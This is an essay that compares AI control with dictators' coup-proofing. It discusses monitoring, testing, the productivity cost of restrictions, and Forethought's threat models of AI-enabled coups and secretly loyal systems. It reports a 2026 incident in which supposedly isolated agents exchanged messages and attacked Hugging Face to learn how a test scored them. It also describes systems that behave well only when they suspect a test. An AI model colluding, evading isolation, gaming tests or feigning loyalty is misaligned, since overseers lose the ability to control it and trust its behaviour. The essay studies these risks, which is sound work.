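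The similarity between copies of a model can also help the overseer. If one copy is loyal, the others may be too, and careful testing of one gives evidence about the rest. By contrast, a ruler who finds one loyal general learns little about the others and cannot make copies of him.

### What a developer can do that a ruler cannot

Shlegeris lists several other advantages. Developers decide what an AI system can reach and how it does its work. They can also test it in staged situations that it would struggle to tell from real ones, because it has less access to the outside world than an employee does. They may be able to estimate how good the system is at a harmful task by training it to attempt that task.

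Retraining may also avoid the kind of resentment that De Bruin suspects new militias and intelligence services provoke in an army. Shlegeris points out that developers can quickly train AI systems to accept new ways of working, while human staff complain. But a system trained to follow a rule might still break it if it had a chance to gain by doing so, just as Saddam's officers obeyed new rules without necessarily becoming loyal.

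Experiments are easier with AI systems than with armies. Political scientists can study hundreds of real coup attempts, but they cannot rerun Syria's history without the Republican Guard. Shlegeris thinks that organisations also lack a systematic way to tell whether their precautions against insiders are sufficient, and mostly rely on checklists, common sense and some staged attacks. A developer can run the same model many times with and without a precaution and compare the results. This would remove the problem of reverse causality, but a disloyal system that suspected a test would have reason to behave well, as a disloyal officer does during an inspection.

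Shlegeris's most doubtful assumption is that AI systems cannot take actions their developers do not know about, whereas officers can meet at home, where the ruler may not be able to listen. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

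The attack seems to have been mainly a way to find out how an automated test scored the agents, not an attempt to seize power. But it shows that a developer can have access to a system's records without knowing in time what the system is doing. The records were so extensive that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A ruler who recorded every officer's telephone calls would have a similar problem, because he would need many people to listen and would have to trust their reports.

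The developer still has its other advantages after the incident. But the incident suggests that a developer has to achieve close surveillance and keep checking that it works, and that plans for AI control should account for the possibility that supposedly separate systems will communicate.

### The cost of keeping control

Shlegeris describes a constant trade-off between productivity and danger. Wider access lets an AI system do more useful work but also more harm. Like the coup-proofed armies that Talmadge studied, an AI system would probably do worse work if it had to wait for permission at every step or could not see what related systems were doing.

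A developer can restrict a strong AI system, as McMahon and Slantchev's ruler does with an able general, or use a weaker one, as Egorov and Sonin's dictator would. Restrictions make sense if most of the danger comes from what the system can access, but they are less reliable if the danger comes from its skill, because a skilled system may find uses for its limited access that the developer did not foresee.

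An AI developer can usually tell that its precautions are slowing work much sooner than a ruler can tell that coup-proofing has weakened his army. An army may go decades without a serious war, so the ruler may not discover the damage until an enemy attacks. The developer can see within days that a restriction has slowed its programmers, and can then loosen or redesign it. It can also reserve its closest scrutiny for rare and risky actions, so that ordinary work continues at nearly full speed.

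Quick feedback could also make companies less careful, because they notice a restriction's drawbacks every day, while the disaster it prevents may never happen. Rulers tend to be too cautious, since a coup threatens them personally while soldiers and civilians suffer much of the harm from a weak army. A company gets the full benefit of moving faster than its competitors but might bear only part of the damage from an AI disaster. Suppose a precaution costs the company $5 million and prevents expected damage of $20 million, of which only $3 million would fall on the company. A company that considered only its own losses would skip the precaution, although society would be better off with it.

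### What long-lived dictators show

History contains many dictatorships, and one satirical argument uses that fact to cast doubt on a pessimistic essay about AI. It applies the essay's reasoning to dictators. A large country needs capable armies and industries, whose members pursue their own goals. Fear is an imprecise way to secure their loyalty, and new circumstances keep shifting power among them. By this reasoning, rebellion or a coup is inevitable, and history should contain few dictatorships or none.

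The writer of one reply took the satire to mean that stable dictatorships should make people more confident of staying in charge of an economy run largely by AI. The writer noted that people could inspect an AI system's internals and read its communications, but would need other AI systems to interpret so much material. Someone would then have to make sure those systems were loyal, and a system gets much harder to oversee as it becomes more capable than its overseer.

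Another reader pointed out that 11 of the roughly 55 authoritarian leaders in power in 2015 were at least 69 years old and seemed likely to die of old age. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because old rulers can still be overthrown. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan was 71 in 2015, and his own forces removed him in 2019. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe was 91, and his army forced him out in 2017.

Long reigns show that a ruler can control people who are collectively stronger than he is, but they are a poor guide to how safe AI control would be. A dictator's subordinates have roughly his own ability, while future AI systems may be far more capable than their overseers. And when a dictator falls, another government usually takes over, so a method that works for thirty years and then fails may look like a success. The same record would be much less reassuring if one failure meant that people lost control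 permanently.

The moral positions in the two cases are also reversed. A coup or uprising against a dictator may free people from oppression, so a dictator's survival is not a success that everyone should want to copy.

### Rulers who no longer need human guards

Shlegeris studies AI systems that might work against their overseers, while Forethought is mostly concerned with AI systems that serve one person or a small group too well. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or change sides, as Bashir's forces did. If AI systems loyal only to the ruler could replace those people, he would no longer depend on their obedience.

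Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could make coups easier. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems. Progress in AI control would not remove these dangers and might even help a would-be dictator, who wants guards that reliably obey him.

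In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview about the Forethought report he co-wrote, Davidson draws on Singh's account of coups. He argues that it could be enough for 10 percent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other 90 percent do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Those passive systems would be like officers who stay in barracks until they know who has won.

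Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to set them up to alert independent people if anyone asks for such help. Refusal alone might not be enough, since counterweights seem to defeat coups largely by resisting them. But an AI system that used force whenever it detected an illegal seizure of power would be dangerous if it misunderstood a political dispute or someone had tampered with it.

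Several of Forethought's other proposals resemble counterbalancing. Governments would buy military AI from several independent providers, and no single person would command enough of it to carry out a coup. The report cites De Bruin's book and acknowledges her comments. In Quinlivan's cases, Saddam and Asad divided their forces but kept control of every line of command, because they wanted protection from everyone else. Forethought, however, also wants to protect the country from its ruler, so it would divide the authority to give orders too.

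Using several providers would add little safety if they all used one company's AI to design their products. Suppose each of three providers has a 5 percent chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. If the problem comes from an AI system that all three used, the chance could be as high as 1 in 20.

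A ruler who replaced his human guards with AI systems would also have to judge correctly whether those systems were loyal. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with systems that only appear loyal, hold power for a time, and then lose it to the systems. A ruler in that position might already have dismissed the soldiers who could have defended him.
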